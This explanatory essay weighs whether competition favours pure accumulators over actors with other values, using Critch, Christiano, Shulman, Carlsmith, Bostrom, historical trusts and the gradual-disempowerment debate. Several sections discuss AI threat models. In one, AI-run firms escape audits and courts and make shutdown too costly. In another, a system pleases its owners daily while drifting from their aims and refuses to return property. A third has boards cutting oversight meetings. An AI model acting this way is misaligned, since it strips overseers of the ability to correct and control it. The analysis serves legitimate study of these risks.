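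Scruples may also earn an actor more money than they cost. For example, people prefer to lend to someone who repays debts even when no court would enforce them.

### Values that pay for themselves

Millidge (2026) builds a general argument on this possibility in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, given as a talk in December 2025. Millidge was responding to the fear, associated with the writer Scott Alexander, that if huge numbers of AI systems compete for scarce resources, any value that doesn't help them multiply will disappear.

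Millidge replies that living things have always competed under such conditions. Plankton drift in a fairly uniform ocean and compete for the same sunlight, yet no single perfect plankton has replaced the others. Energy an organism uses for one ability isn't available for another, so species specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals and predators adapt to it, and its advantage shrinks.

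The same competition produced human beings and, in Millidge's view, their values. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection leads animals to support friends who will later support them, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Envy helps stop anyone becoming so powerful that they can ignore everyone else. Societies later turned such drives into ideas like justice, duty and charity, which they teach to each generation because these ideas keep people cooperating.

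In the formula, a value of this kind lowers the retained share but raises *R*. Suppose a selfish actor earns 5 per cent a year and spends nothing on others. A friendly actor spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on helping its partners, who bring it better business, so it earns 7 per cent. Its wealth grows by a factor of 1.07 × 0.99 = 1.059, or 5.9 per cent a year, compared with the selfish actor's 5 per cent. The friendly actor grows faster as long as its return is above about 6.1 per cent.

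Millidge lists six conditions for values like these to evolve, and discusses how AI might change most of them.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperative values | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can join together against a bully | One AI might become stronger than all the others combined |
| Interactions from which both sides gain | Trade is better than fighting | An AI that wants only paperclips may have little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
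| Ways of preventing cheating and deception | Many human values exist to keep cheats in check | If AI systems can read one another's thoughts, cheating may end, and those values may go with it |
| Memory and reputation | Someone who cheats today loses partners tomorrow | Better memories should help |
| Good communication | Partners can make agreements | AI systems might share thoughts directly, or even merge |
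| Limited computing power | A rule such as "do not steal" saves working out each case | An AI might calculate exactly when betrayal pays |

To put the condition about memory and reputation into numbers, suppose two partners each earn 3 units a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A partner that cheats a cooperator earns 5 in that round and 1 in each later round, because nobody cooperates with it again. If the chance of another round is always *p*, cooperating earns an average total of 3/(1 − *p*) and cheating earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperating earns more when *p* is above one half.

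Equal power is probably the hardest condition to guarantee. Millidge points out that being stronger than any one rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together, and expects coalition politics to matter between those two levels of power. On trade, a reply to Millidge's talk suggests even an AI obsessed with paperclips and one obsessed with staplers could gain by merging into one system that cared about both in proportion to their bargaining power.

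Most of the other objections are about whether cooperation by AI systems, if it happened, would preserve anything valuable. One commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People drop useful habits as soon as the habits stop working, just as they switch to a better calendar. An AI that was friendly only for its own benefit would likewise betray its partners once betrayal benefited it more, and the commenter does not consider this real friendship. Evolution gave humans affection that survives a change in circumstances, but a capable AI could work out the benefits of cooperation without feeling any affection.

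Another commenter doubts that the cooperation would include humans, arguing that corporations have reputations and make agreements, yet nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world containing only corporations would be dead. Someone else replies that humans developed goodness towards others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge largely concedes these points, answering that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't do so reliably, and that the cooperation it produces need not involve humans.

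Competition therefore supports kindness only to the extent that others return it. Suppose a third actor is like the friendly one but spends another 1 per cent of its wealth each year on people who can never do anything in return. After a century it has about 36 per cent as much wealth as the friendly actor. If it instead helps a fixed number of people at a fixed cost as it gets richer, its wealth settles at about 83 per cent of the friendly actor's.

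Supporting humans in an economy run by AI could be a fixed cost of this kind, provided that human numbers and living standards don't rise in step with the economy. In his dispute with Christiano, Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but he expected the damage to come early, while several groups were still competing to develop advanced AI. After ten years in the example, the actor with the fixed cost has about 93 per cent as much as the friendly actor, and the one with the proportional cost has about 90 per cent, so the kind of cost makes little difference if a decisive contest happens within that decade.

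## Accumulation as a means and accumulation as an end

Shulman's Eudaimonians gather star systems to fill with happy people later, while his Locusts only want to expand. If both can expand in the same way, neither should gain on the other. Critch and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about whether companies on Earth with other goals could keep up with pure accumulators in this way, and Carlsmith has since argued that a pure accumulator may have advantages that nobody else can copy.

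### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that any strategy one group can use to gain long-run influence is also open to groups with other values. If so, a group that starts with a given share of the world's resources can expect to end up with roughly the same share of influence.

The name comes from an old argument about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the player who moves second had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

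Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proved a version for many players in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total payoff among them. The rules treat everyone alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap payoffs. The payoffs may depend on something nobody knows, such as which technology will be important.

Suppose 20 of 100 players are pure accumulators and the other 80 want resources for some other purpose. The 80 can form four groups of 20, and each group can copy the accumulators' method, including any random choices. Since the rules treat all five groups alike, each group expects a fifth of the total. The 80 players therefore expect to keep their 80 per cent, even if they don't know which technology will be important. They also don't need to be better organised than the accumulators, because each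 group only has to coordinate its own 20 members.

For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total. It has to know what the other players are doing, but it doesn't have to be cleverer than they are.

Minorities have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number share the total. If 51 of the 100 players secretly agree on a random number, the other 49 together get less than 0.1 per cent of the total on average. A commenter on *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* pointed out that in some games, even a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players can't be sure of more than half the total.

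Copying is also harder in the real world, where the best action depends on an actor's circumstances. A landlocked country can't copy a neighbour that grew rich from its harbour. It would have to copy how the neighbour turned its circumstances into wealth, and Taylor did not know how to work that out from another actor's behaviour. But the country has this problem whatever it wants wealth for, so the problem doesn't favour pure accumulators.

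The fixed total is a more serious restriction. If the players can destroy what they are competing for, a reckless player can threaten to do so, and a player who would hate to lose it can't make the same threat convincingly.

### The production web

In Critch's story of the Production Web, published in March 2021, competing companies automate until they can trade with one another and need nothing from people. Most steps look attractive at the time. The companies give the workers they replace generous retirement packages and sell people many goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone, because competition law mainly protects consumer welfare. The companies also stop using banks and pay one another in digital currencies, so auditors have no paper trail to follow. In another version, some people ask their governments to shut the network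 down, but the governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It doesn't matter who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else might be easier than keeping one member away from the restaurant.

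Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce works in a similar way. If regulators closed one automated company, or engineers gave one AI system better goals, another company could take over its role in the network. So he wants to reduce the pressure, and also to give each system a strong preference against pushing people aside.

### Would obedient firms fall behind?

Christiano questioned Critch's claim that entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to win. He asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. He argued that a firm that obeyed its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same trade network and produce just as efficiently. Competition makes firms produce and save, he wrote, but it doesn't determine what their owners eventually do with the proceeds.

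This is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to companies. It fails if the owners keep taking money out, because firms that reinvest everything will outgrow theirs. Christiano expected this objection and answered it with Shulman's estimate that preserving human values would take very few resources, even over cosmic distances. He thought differences in saving were more likely to do harm by causing a race into space or a war between high-saving and low-saving blocs. People and their AI systems could try to prevent both with treaties.

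Critch expected human values to be a competitive disadvantage early on rather than in the long run, and described how this might happen in a firm whose AI was highly, though not perfectly, aligned. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each company's board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

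Suppose an automated firm doubles in size every twelve months without these meetings and every fourteen months with them. After five years, the firm that holds meetings is 61 per cent as large as its rival, and after ten years it is 37 per cent as large. Even if both firms reinvest all their profits, the one with meetings falls behind because it earns a lower return. The low cost of supporting people therefore doesn't tell us how much it costs to supervise an AI system.

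The meetings would put no firm at a disadvantage if every board had to hold them, which is why Critch called the outcome a failure of bargaining. They would also be unnecessary if the AI could be trusted to do what the board wanted without them, and Christiano concentrated on this point. He replied that a system is a central example of the misaligned AI researchers are trying to prevent if it keeps its owners content from day to day while moving steadily further from what they really want. He said the same of a system that takes people's property and won't return it when they ask. He also wondered why the machines in the story could secure electricity for their factories but not food and oxygen for the people they served.

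Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 does not. The result is less than one part in a trillion trillion. Small losses at each of a million steps could therefore leave almost nothing of what the board wanted, if nobody corrects them along the way. Christiano also accepted degrees of alignment, but he thought the companies in the story were very badly misaligned.

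One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different meetings. If a single team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed. Christiano's description was more accurate if correcting it took a large part of the effort that had gone into training it. Vanessa Kosoy argued that people with obedient AI could ask it to design systems that were better at cooperating, and she thought the question needed much more research.

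Shulman argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if their leaders understood the danger of an unregulated AI race. He put the annual output of the United States at over $20 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were obedient and honest, leaders would learn that the race was likely to kill them along with everyone else. The governments were rich enough to pay heavily for a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared their motives to those that have prevented nuclear war, which are more selfish than the motives for protecting the climate. He added that this could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

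Critch asked whether this meant that the United States and China wouldn't race to the bottom. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Shulman accepted that the two countries might knowingly take enormous risks even with obedient advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to see how competition between company boards could end in extinction unless AI badly failed to serve both companies and governments.

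Christiano has the better argument about pure accumulators, because a firm whose owners want to spend their wealth later can invest just as much as a firm that will never spend it. But Critch's bargaining problem doesn't depend on pure accumulators. Boards that all wanted to use their profits to help people could still cancel the meetings because they feared one another. Shulman's answer depends on governments acting in time, and Critch's estimate is a guess about whether they will.

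### Wasteful races and lasting advantages

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition that favours particular values. Two countries that fear each other may both build arsenals they would rather do without. Because both would gain from disarming, they can solve this by agreeing to do so, though that may be difficult in practice. But a country that wants weapons for their own sake has no reason to agree.

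A standard economic model of contests shows how the two cases differ. Suppose two civilisations each own half a galaxy and compete for an empty galaxy next door. They burn some of what they own to launch ships, and each gets a share of the new galaxy in proportion to what it burned. Burning slightly more increases a civilisation's share at the rate

rival's burn / (total burn)².

A civilisation that wants to use its resources keeps burning them until each extra unit burned gains it only one unit in return. If both sides are like this, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy. If one side is replaced by Locusts, which care only about new territory, they burn everything they have, and the other side's best response is to burn 0.21 of a galaxy.

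| Situation | Civilisation that wants to use its resources | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to use resources, and they agree to share the new galaxy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both want to use resources, and they race | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The rival is a civilisation of Locusts, and they race | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A treaty with the Locusts could still spare the other side the resources it would use up in a race, but it wouldn't divide the new galaxy equally. The Locusts can win 0.71 of the galaxy by racing, so they won't accept less, while a rival that wanted to use its resources would accept half.

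Suppose the two sides compete for one new galaxy after another, and the civilisation that wants to use its resources plans only one galaxy ahead. After five rounds, it has almost stopped racing and holds 0.62 of a galaxy, while the Locusts hold 0.98. The Locusts win nearly all of each new galaxy but burn it to reach the next, so they never own more than one galaxy's worth. The other side keeps almost two fifths of what is left, if it can defend it, but the resources the Locusts have burned are a greater loss than the share they still hold.

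### One per cent faster

Suppose Carlsmith's Locusts do gain 1 per cent in speed by burning the galaxies they reach. If the galaxies are equally far apart, the Locusts have taken 101 steps by the time a slower civilisation has taken 100. If the two spread in opposite directions and can defend what they reach, the slower one ends up with almost half of the galaxies, all still intact.

The advantage can be much larger if both spread in every direction. Suppose the Locusts start a million light-years from the slower civilisation. On the far side of that civilisation, the Locusts' ships catch up with the slower ships after 100 million light-years and reach everything beyond that point first. The slower civilisation is left with a bubble about 100 million light-years across. If the two started 50 million light-years apart, the bubble would be about 5 billion light-years across. Shulman thought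 that only galaxies within a few billion light-years could ever be reached.

The outcome then depends on whether the slower civilisation can defend its bubble. If it can't, the Locusts will burn its galaxies too, even though it may have far more resources for a war because it has burned less. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people tell him that defence will be easier in space. Hanson assumed that it would be, and thought that the settlers' behaviour would also depend on their "personalities" (their strategies and goals) and on how strongly they coordinated.

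The number of steps also matters, because Locusts may be rare at first. In the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, ships travel short distances, so the fastest have many generations in which to gain ground. *Space races*, a paper on how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which takes only a few generations. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations if ships travel 10 light-years at a time. If a civilisation sends ships directly to distant galaxies, there may be only one or two generations, which leaves selection little time to turn a few Locusts into a majority.

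### Hobbyists and outsourcers

Competition might also remove what people value long before anyone leaves the solar system. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines people who copy their minds into computers and then pay specialists to do their arithmetic, put their thoughts into words and make decisions about their lives. Copies that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The resulting society is rich and intelligent but may no longer contain anyone who is conscious.

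In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People who enjoy dancing, friendship and philosophy can't compete with them.

The strategy-stealing assumption suggests answering this second danger by working now and leaving enjoyment for later. That is harder for the outsourcers, because if a mind replaces its own judgement and awareness in order to compete, there may be nobody left to enjoy the rewards unless it leaves instructions for restoring itself and its successors follow them.

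Bostrom points out that people who keep such pleasures could lose everything they own to their competitors, or keep it while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have served better purposes. But he allows that competitors without inner life might be useful. If robots made the economy twenty times as large, people whose share fell from 50 to 10 per cent would still have four times as much as before.

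He gives three reasons why a free market might not protect these people. Powerful competitors could rob them or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Their own values could change over time. And although millions of people might want such lives to exist in the distant future, each could leave the others to pay for them.

A change in values can decide the outcome even when strategy-stealing works perfectly. Suppose actors with a purpose grow exactly as fast as pure accumulators, but in each generation 1 per cent of them forget the purpose and go on accumulating. If no accumulator ever acquires a purpose, 37 per cent of the original group still have one after 100 generations, and 5 per cent after 300. Carlsmith suspects that valuing resources for their own sake is also an advantage, which would speed up the change. Reliable copying of goals would slow it down, but Bostrom notes that new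 goals can also arise through learning and growth, which reliable copying doesn't prevent.

### What prevention would cost

Bostrom thinks a ban on outsourcing would be crude and expensive. He prefers to tax it and subsidise the kinds of minds people value, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the greatest returns. A single country could not do this for long, because it would fall behind countries that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that the world would need a singleton, an order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of the leading powers or even a shared moral code that people enforced.

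A war might produce a similar order, but it would do much more harm. Bostrom doesn't expect the two sides to divide neatly into people who love dancing and pure competitors, so if members of an alliance could commit themselves to it permanently, some of the dancers might join the winning side and be safe from then on. He would rather reach such an order without a war, but he also warns that a singleton could turn into a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

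Carlsmith shares this fear. To keep Locusts from taking over, a government might have to forbid anyone to create minds with their values. It might also have to limit space settlement, population growth, new technology or armies. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Supporters of such controls tend to imagine the best version of them, but might get a tyranny, or a stagnant society with the faults of an old monopoly. The controls could also fail, because a society would have to foresee its own conflicts and changes of values while leaving itself room to learn.

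Carlsmith also asks how bad a world of Locusts would be. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Competition might produce a changing variety of creatures, as it has in nature, rather than endless copies of one. But it might also produce great suffering, and he thinks that risk is too high to simply let competition run. He concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on values like the Locusts', despite the dangers of such limits.

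The case for these limits is much weaker if defence takes few resources and actors with a purpose can save as much as anyone else. People would then give up a great deal of freedom to prevent what might be a small loss of territory. Limits are easier to justify if a few Locusts could seize or destroy what everyone else had built.

### Patience at the frontier

Pure accumulators can seem short-sighted because they hurry. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson worked out which preferences selection would favour among colonists who spread from star to star with nobody to enforce property rights ahead of them. Colonists at the front send out many ships, but on average only one from each star survives to found a new colony. Over many generations, the descendants of those who travelled fastest on average come to dominate the frontier.

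Hanson says these colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the frontier. In his model, the value of a new colony depends only on how far it is behind the frontier when it is founded. A colonist would therefore trade one colony at the frontier today for two colonies at the frontier in a million years. Two colonies founded in a million years at the frontier's present location would be worth much less, because the frontier would by then be far ahead of them.

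Someone who stayed at one star would see Hanson's colonists rush past, leaving most of the starlight and other slow resources unused. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. But someone who travelled with the frontier would see them invest with a discount rate of zero. The colonists at the front even delay leaving each star. If the danger of losing a ship is the same at every point of the journey, they wait until growth at their star begins to slow.

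Impatience would make a pure accumulator less successful. Suppose two accumulators care only about how rich they are in each future year, but one has a discount rate of 6 per cent and the other a rate of 20 per cent. Each can either let its wealth grow by 5 per cent a year or start a project that leaves its wealth unchanged for nine years, doubles it in the tenth and then lets it grow by 5 per cent a year. If each starts with one unit of wealth, the following values are its total discounted wealth over all future years.

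| Discount rate | Steady growth | Project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 105 | 125 | Project |
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.6 | Steady growth |

From the tenth year on, the impatient accumulator is 19 per cent poorer than the patient one. So if Critch's "myopic" refers to time, it describes a weakness in an accumulator.

Accumulation also doesn't need to be easy to measure for competition to favour it. On Hanson's frontier, colonists gain a star by reaching it first, and nobody scores them or decides how much they get. Measurement could explain how the companies in the Production Web acquired their goals, since developers tuned their software for productivity. But the companies spread because they control land, factories and energy, and a company that was only good at improving its reported figures would lose to them. A company run by an AI system with a goal nobody could measure would grow just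 as fast if it reinvested everything with equal skill.

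## What has stopped patient accumulators

In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Yet no family, fund or church owns most of the Earth, although people have been saving for thousands of years. This is partly because small differences in patience take centuries to matter and heirs rarely share all their parents' aims. Franklin, Thellusson and the medieval Church each tried to hold property for a very long time, and they ran into other obstacles.

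### Franklin's two funds

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city had to lend the money at 5 per cent to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to set up in business. *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1960) quotes Franklin's forecast that the Boston fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which it would reach £4,061,000. His arithmetic was right, because money at 5 per cent grows about 131-fold in a century.

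Boston received its £1,000 as $4,444.44, so at that exchange rate Franklin expected each city to end up with about $18 million. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined forecast at $36 million. According to Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, after two centuries Boston had $4.5 million, about a quarter of what Franklin expected, and Philadelphia had $2 million, about a ninth.

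Philadelphia's fund went wrong early. *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reprints an 1837 report by a committee of the city council. Of the 112 borrowers who then held the fund's money, 109 had broken the terms of their loans. Nineteen had never paid anything, some in 34 years. The managers had waited so long to demand repayment that 58 of the debts might no longer be enforceable in court. With compound interest the fund should have reached $39,833. It would have held $23,627 if every borrower had paid what they owed, which the committee thought hopeless, and its real value was probably closer to $16,000.

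Boston had about $24,300 at almost the same date, but more than nine tenths of it was on deposit with an insurance company that paid about 5⅓ per cent. Boston's treasurer explained that guarantors had to repay the loans so often that new borrowers struggled to find any. The number of apprentices also fell. By 1866 less than 1 per cent of the fund was in loans, and the managers made the last one in 1886. Boston's fund therefore grew faster partly because its managers had stopped making the loans Franklin wanted.

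Boston's fund still fell behind Franklin's plan. The court's figures imply that it held about $391,000 in 1891, when his forecast was equivalent to $582,000. It had grown by 4.6 per cent a year. After the managers made the first payout in 1894, growth averaged about 4 per cent. That small difference matters over a century, because at 4 per cent money grows only 51-fold. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* lists incompetence, lack of interest, poor records and corruption among the two cities' other problems.

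Even full success would not have made the funds powerful. The historian Whitfield Bell told Butterfield that £2,000 in 1790 might have bought as much as $1 million in 1990. By that estimate, Boston's final sum could buy only about nine times as much as Franklin's original gift to the city. On the usual estimates, the American economy grew by slightly more than 5 per cent a year over the two centuries, before adjusting for inflation, so a fund that earned exactly 5 per cent and spent nothing would have shrunk relative to the economy.

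People also argued over the money whenever they had a chance of getting it. Franklin's heirs sued for it in 1891 and lost, as Swett describes in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, and the city and the managers then argued for years over who had the right to run the fund. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature agreed to let the foundation that managed the fund give all of it to the technical school that the first payout had built. The court refused to allow this because Franklin had wanted to leave something to later generations too. In 1993 it ruled that the trust had ended on 30 June 1991 and that the city and state should share nearly $5 million, as Nealon (1993) reported. Boston gave its money to the school anyway. In Philadelphia, the mayor's office planned to spend some of the money on a concert by Aretha Franklin, but changed its plans after public criticism.

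### The Thellusson trust

When Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, died in 1797, he left his wife and children comfortable sums and put the rest, around £600,000, into a trust. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until all his sons, and all grandsons born or conceived before his death, had died. The eldest male descendants of his three sons would then divide everything, so nobody alive at his death could receive a share.

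The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes the response to Thellusson's will. Lawyers calculated that the trust would be worth over £19 million if it lasted seventy years and earned 5 per cent. The landed classes were already uneasy about bankers who bought estates and seats in Parliament, as Thellusson's eldest son had done. Lord Loughborough, the judge who upheld the will in 1799, thought it unkind but lawful, so he introduced a law against such trusts. Another peer, Lord Hawkesbury, warned of the danger to the state from "too great a mass of property" in one person's hands.

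The Accumulations Act of 1800 passed by 50 votes to 3. It allowed a trust to accumulate income only for the lifetime of the person who set it up, for 21 years after that person's death, or while certain heirs were under age. At 5 per cent, money almost triples in 21 years. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, but Loughborough said several other people had asked their lawyers for similar wills. The Act's main provisions lasted more than two centuries.

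The trust that alarmed Parliament never became large. It ended in 1856, and three years later the estate amounted to little more than £500,000. Growth of 5 per cent a year would have produced over £10 million. The family and the lawyers spent about sixty years in court, which resulted in more than 950 court orders and legal costs of about £150,000.

But legal costs can't explain the whole gap. When Thellusson died, the estate brought in nearly £20,000 a year, a return of only 3.3 per cent on £600,000. If the trustees had reinvested all of it at the same rate, they would have had just over £4 million at the end. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, puts spending on law and management up to 1833 at £178,827, or about a quarter of the income. If costs had taken a quarter throughout, the estate should still have reached about £2.6 million.

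An actuary had predicted that the Thellusson trust would reach nearly £3.7 million by 1825, though his estimate left out running costs. In 1833 Sir James Scarlett told the House of Commons that the trust had saved less than £25,000 out of its huge revenue. William Tooke said that the family had directed everything done under the will, that the trustees had bought estates to suit the family, and that much of the spending had gone to the people with the greatest stake in the trust. If Tooke was right, the relatives whom Thellusson had tried to make wait found ways to use the money anyway.

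### The medieval Church

The English Church held land for much longer than Franklin's or Thellusson's trustees. Medieval English landholders usually owed services to a lord, who could also profit when they died. If the heir was a child, the lord controlled the land until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he took it back. A monastery never died, so once it owned a field, the lord could never profit this way again. Lawyers said such land had passed into mortmain, or "dead hand".

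Edward I's law of 1279, printed in the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Mortmain*, forbade anyone to transfer land into mortmain. If someone did, the immediate lord had a year to seize the land. If he didn't, the next lord up had six months, and eventually the king could take it. The king complained that the kingdom was losing services meant for its defence. *Quia Emptores*, a law of 1290, let people sell land freely provided the buyer owed services to the seller's lord, and repeated that these sales must not put land into mortmain.

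According to *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents (2012)*, the first of these laws followed decades of anxiety among landlords, and historians have never fully agreed on its causes. Some doubt that the Church was still gaining land at a threatening rate by then. As with Thellusson, lawmakers may have responded to an exaggerated fear. Kings later granted licences to acquire land anyway, and increasingly used them to raise money. The restrictions slowed the Church's acquisition of land but left it with what it already had.

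The Church kept its English monasteries for another two and a half centuries. Peyton (2020), in *The Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, cites estimates that monasteries held between 5 and 16 per cent of all land in England, and the Church as a whole perhaps a third. In the 1530s Henry VIII was short of money. He had broken with the Pope and lost a French pension, and he feared an invasion. In 1535 his commissioners surveyed the income of every church property in England and Wales, and Parliament then ordered the closure of monasteries with incomes below £200 a year.

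Only 30 per cent of the small monasteries closed in 1536, because many got permission to stay open. About half of those had to pay for it. After rebellions in which tens of thousands of people took up arms, the king turned to the large monasteries. He executed a few abbots, and every large monastery then surrendered its property. The Crown melted down the bells to make cannons and sold most of the land within a few decades to pay for war with France.

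Money was probably not Henry's only motive. Peyton notes that he also closed friaries, which owned almost nothing, and that some leading critics of his divorce were monks. Poor returns don't explain the monasteries' end either, since Peyton finds no lasting economic difference between former monastic land and land that had always had secular owners. Monks could not sell their land (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021, *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*), which kept abbots from selling it to spend the proceeds but did not keep the king from taking it.

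### Economic and political selection

Economic selection changes an actor's share through growth and loss. Political selection happens when people with power decide what an actor may own or do. Franklin's funds lost ground almost entirely for economic reasons, and nobody in power tried to stop them growing. The Church did well economically for centuries before it lost its monasteries through political decisions. Thellusson's own trust failed to grow for economic reasons, while Parliament stopped others from copying it.

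Kings and parliaments objected to holdings outside their control that were large or looked likely to become so, not to patience itself. This gives accumulators a reason to stay inconspicuous. Suppose patient actors start with 1 per cent of a country's wealth and gain on everyone else by 4.2 per cent a year, as in the earlier example with logarithmic utility. They reach 20 per cent after about 78 years. If the government takes everything from any single owner who reaches that share, a single patient fund gets no further, but twenty unconnected families with 1 per cent each may attract no attention.

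The timing of government seizures also matters. If many patient owners each face a separate 1 in 250 chance of losing everything each year, the group's annual growth falls by only 0.4 percentage points. But Henry VIII took all the monasteries within about four years. Owners who are similar, or who belong to one organisation, may lose everything together.

Three cases can't show how often patient accumulators are stopped. Thellusson and the monasteries are famous because they alarmed people, and funds that grew quietly are less likely to appear in legal histories.

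### What obedient AI would change

The cases suggest at least six obstacles, and obedient AI would affect them differently.

| Obstacle | Example | Probable effect of obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | A quarter of the Thellusson income went on law and management | Lower costs |
| Poor returns | Philadelphia's unpaid loans | Fewer mistakes, although rivals make fewer too |
| Goals that change with new staff | Boston's managers gave up lending | Much less change, if the AI follows the founder's wishes |
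| Legal limits | The laws of 1279 and 1800 | Easier both to enforce and to get around |
| Taxes and fees | Payments by monasteries that wanted to stay open | Depends on who controls the government |
| Seizure | Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries | Possibly easier, because a government needs fewer people's help |

Better management would help long-lived funds more than it would help most of their rivals, because a living owner notices when borrowers stop paying. In Philadelphia, the managers did nothing for 34 years, and nobody lost their own money as a result. An AI system could demand every payment on the day it was due.

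The largest change may be to the goals themselves. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano blamed new staff for the drift in a foundation's priorities. Suppose a foundation replaces all its managers every twenty years, and each new group keeps 90 per cent of the previous group's commitment to the founder's purpose. After two centuries, or ten replacements, about 35 per cent of the original commitment would remain. If an AI system kept 99.9 per cent at each of ten replacements, about 99 per cent would remain.

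This works only if the AI's principal is the founder. After a founder dies, somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys. In Boston the foundation's managers wanted to end the trust more than thirty years early, and an AI that obeyed them would have helped them argue for that in court. One that obeyed Franklin would have opposed them, but it might also have kept looking for married apprentices under 25 long after almost none existed. Thellusson's relatives would have tried to gain control of his AI, as they appear to have gained control of his trustees.

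AI could make seizure easier. Henry VIII's government depended on local officials, who made concessions to the northern rebels without his approval because they faced nine well-equipped forces. A ruler whose soldiers and tax collectors were obedient AI systems would need much less cooperation. An accumulator's own AI could defend it in court or look for somewhere safer to keep its wealth, but that would help little if the government controlled the courts and the army.

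### Would human owners stay in control?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. In their view, institutions serve human interests fairly well mainly because they need human work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and most demand comes from consumers, who mostly live on wages. If AI replaces workers, that money goes elsewhere. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

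Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property before, but those governments still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to keep them alive, a limit that AI could remove.

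Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objected in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages is different from losing ownership. Some people would still own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, competition from newly made AI systems might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson also saw no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital, since an owner can let an AI make money freely and still keep the profits.

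Davidson therefore expected wealth and power to concentrate in a few people's hands, rather than all humans losing both. Like Shulman, Davidson expected honest AI advisers to warn leaders in time. There are also only dozens of heads of leading states and AI companies, few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite technical alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

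One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that property rights depend on the state, and that this would matter more once people lived on investments or benefits. Davidson asked why it would matter more, since property already depends completely on the state. Another author answered that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

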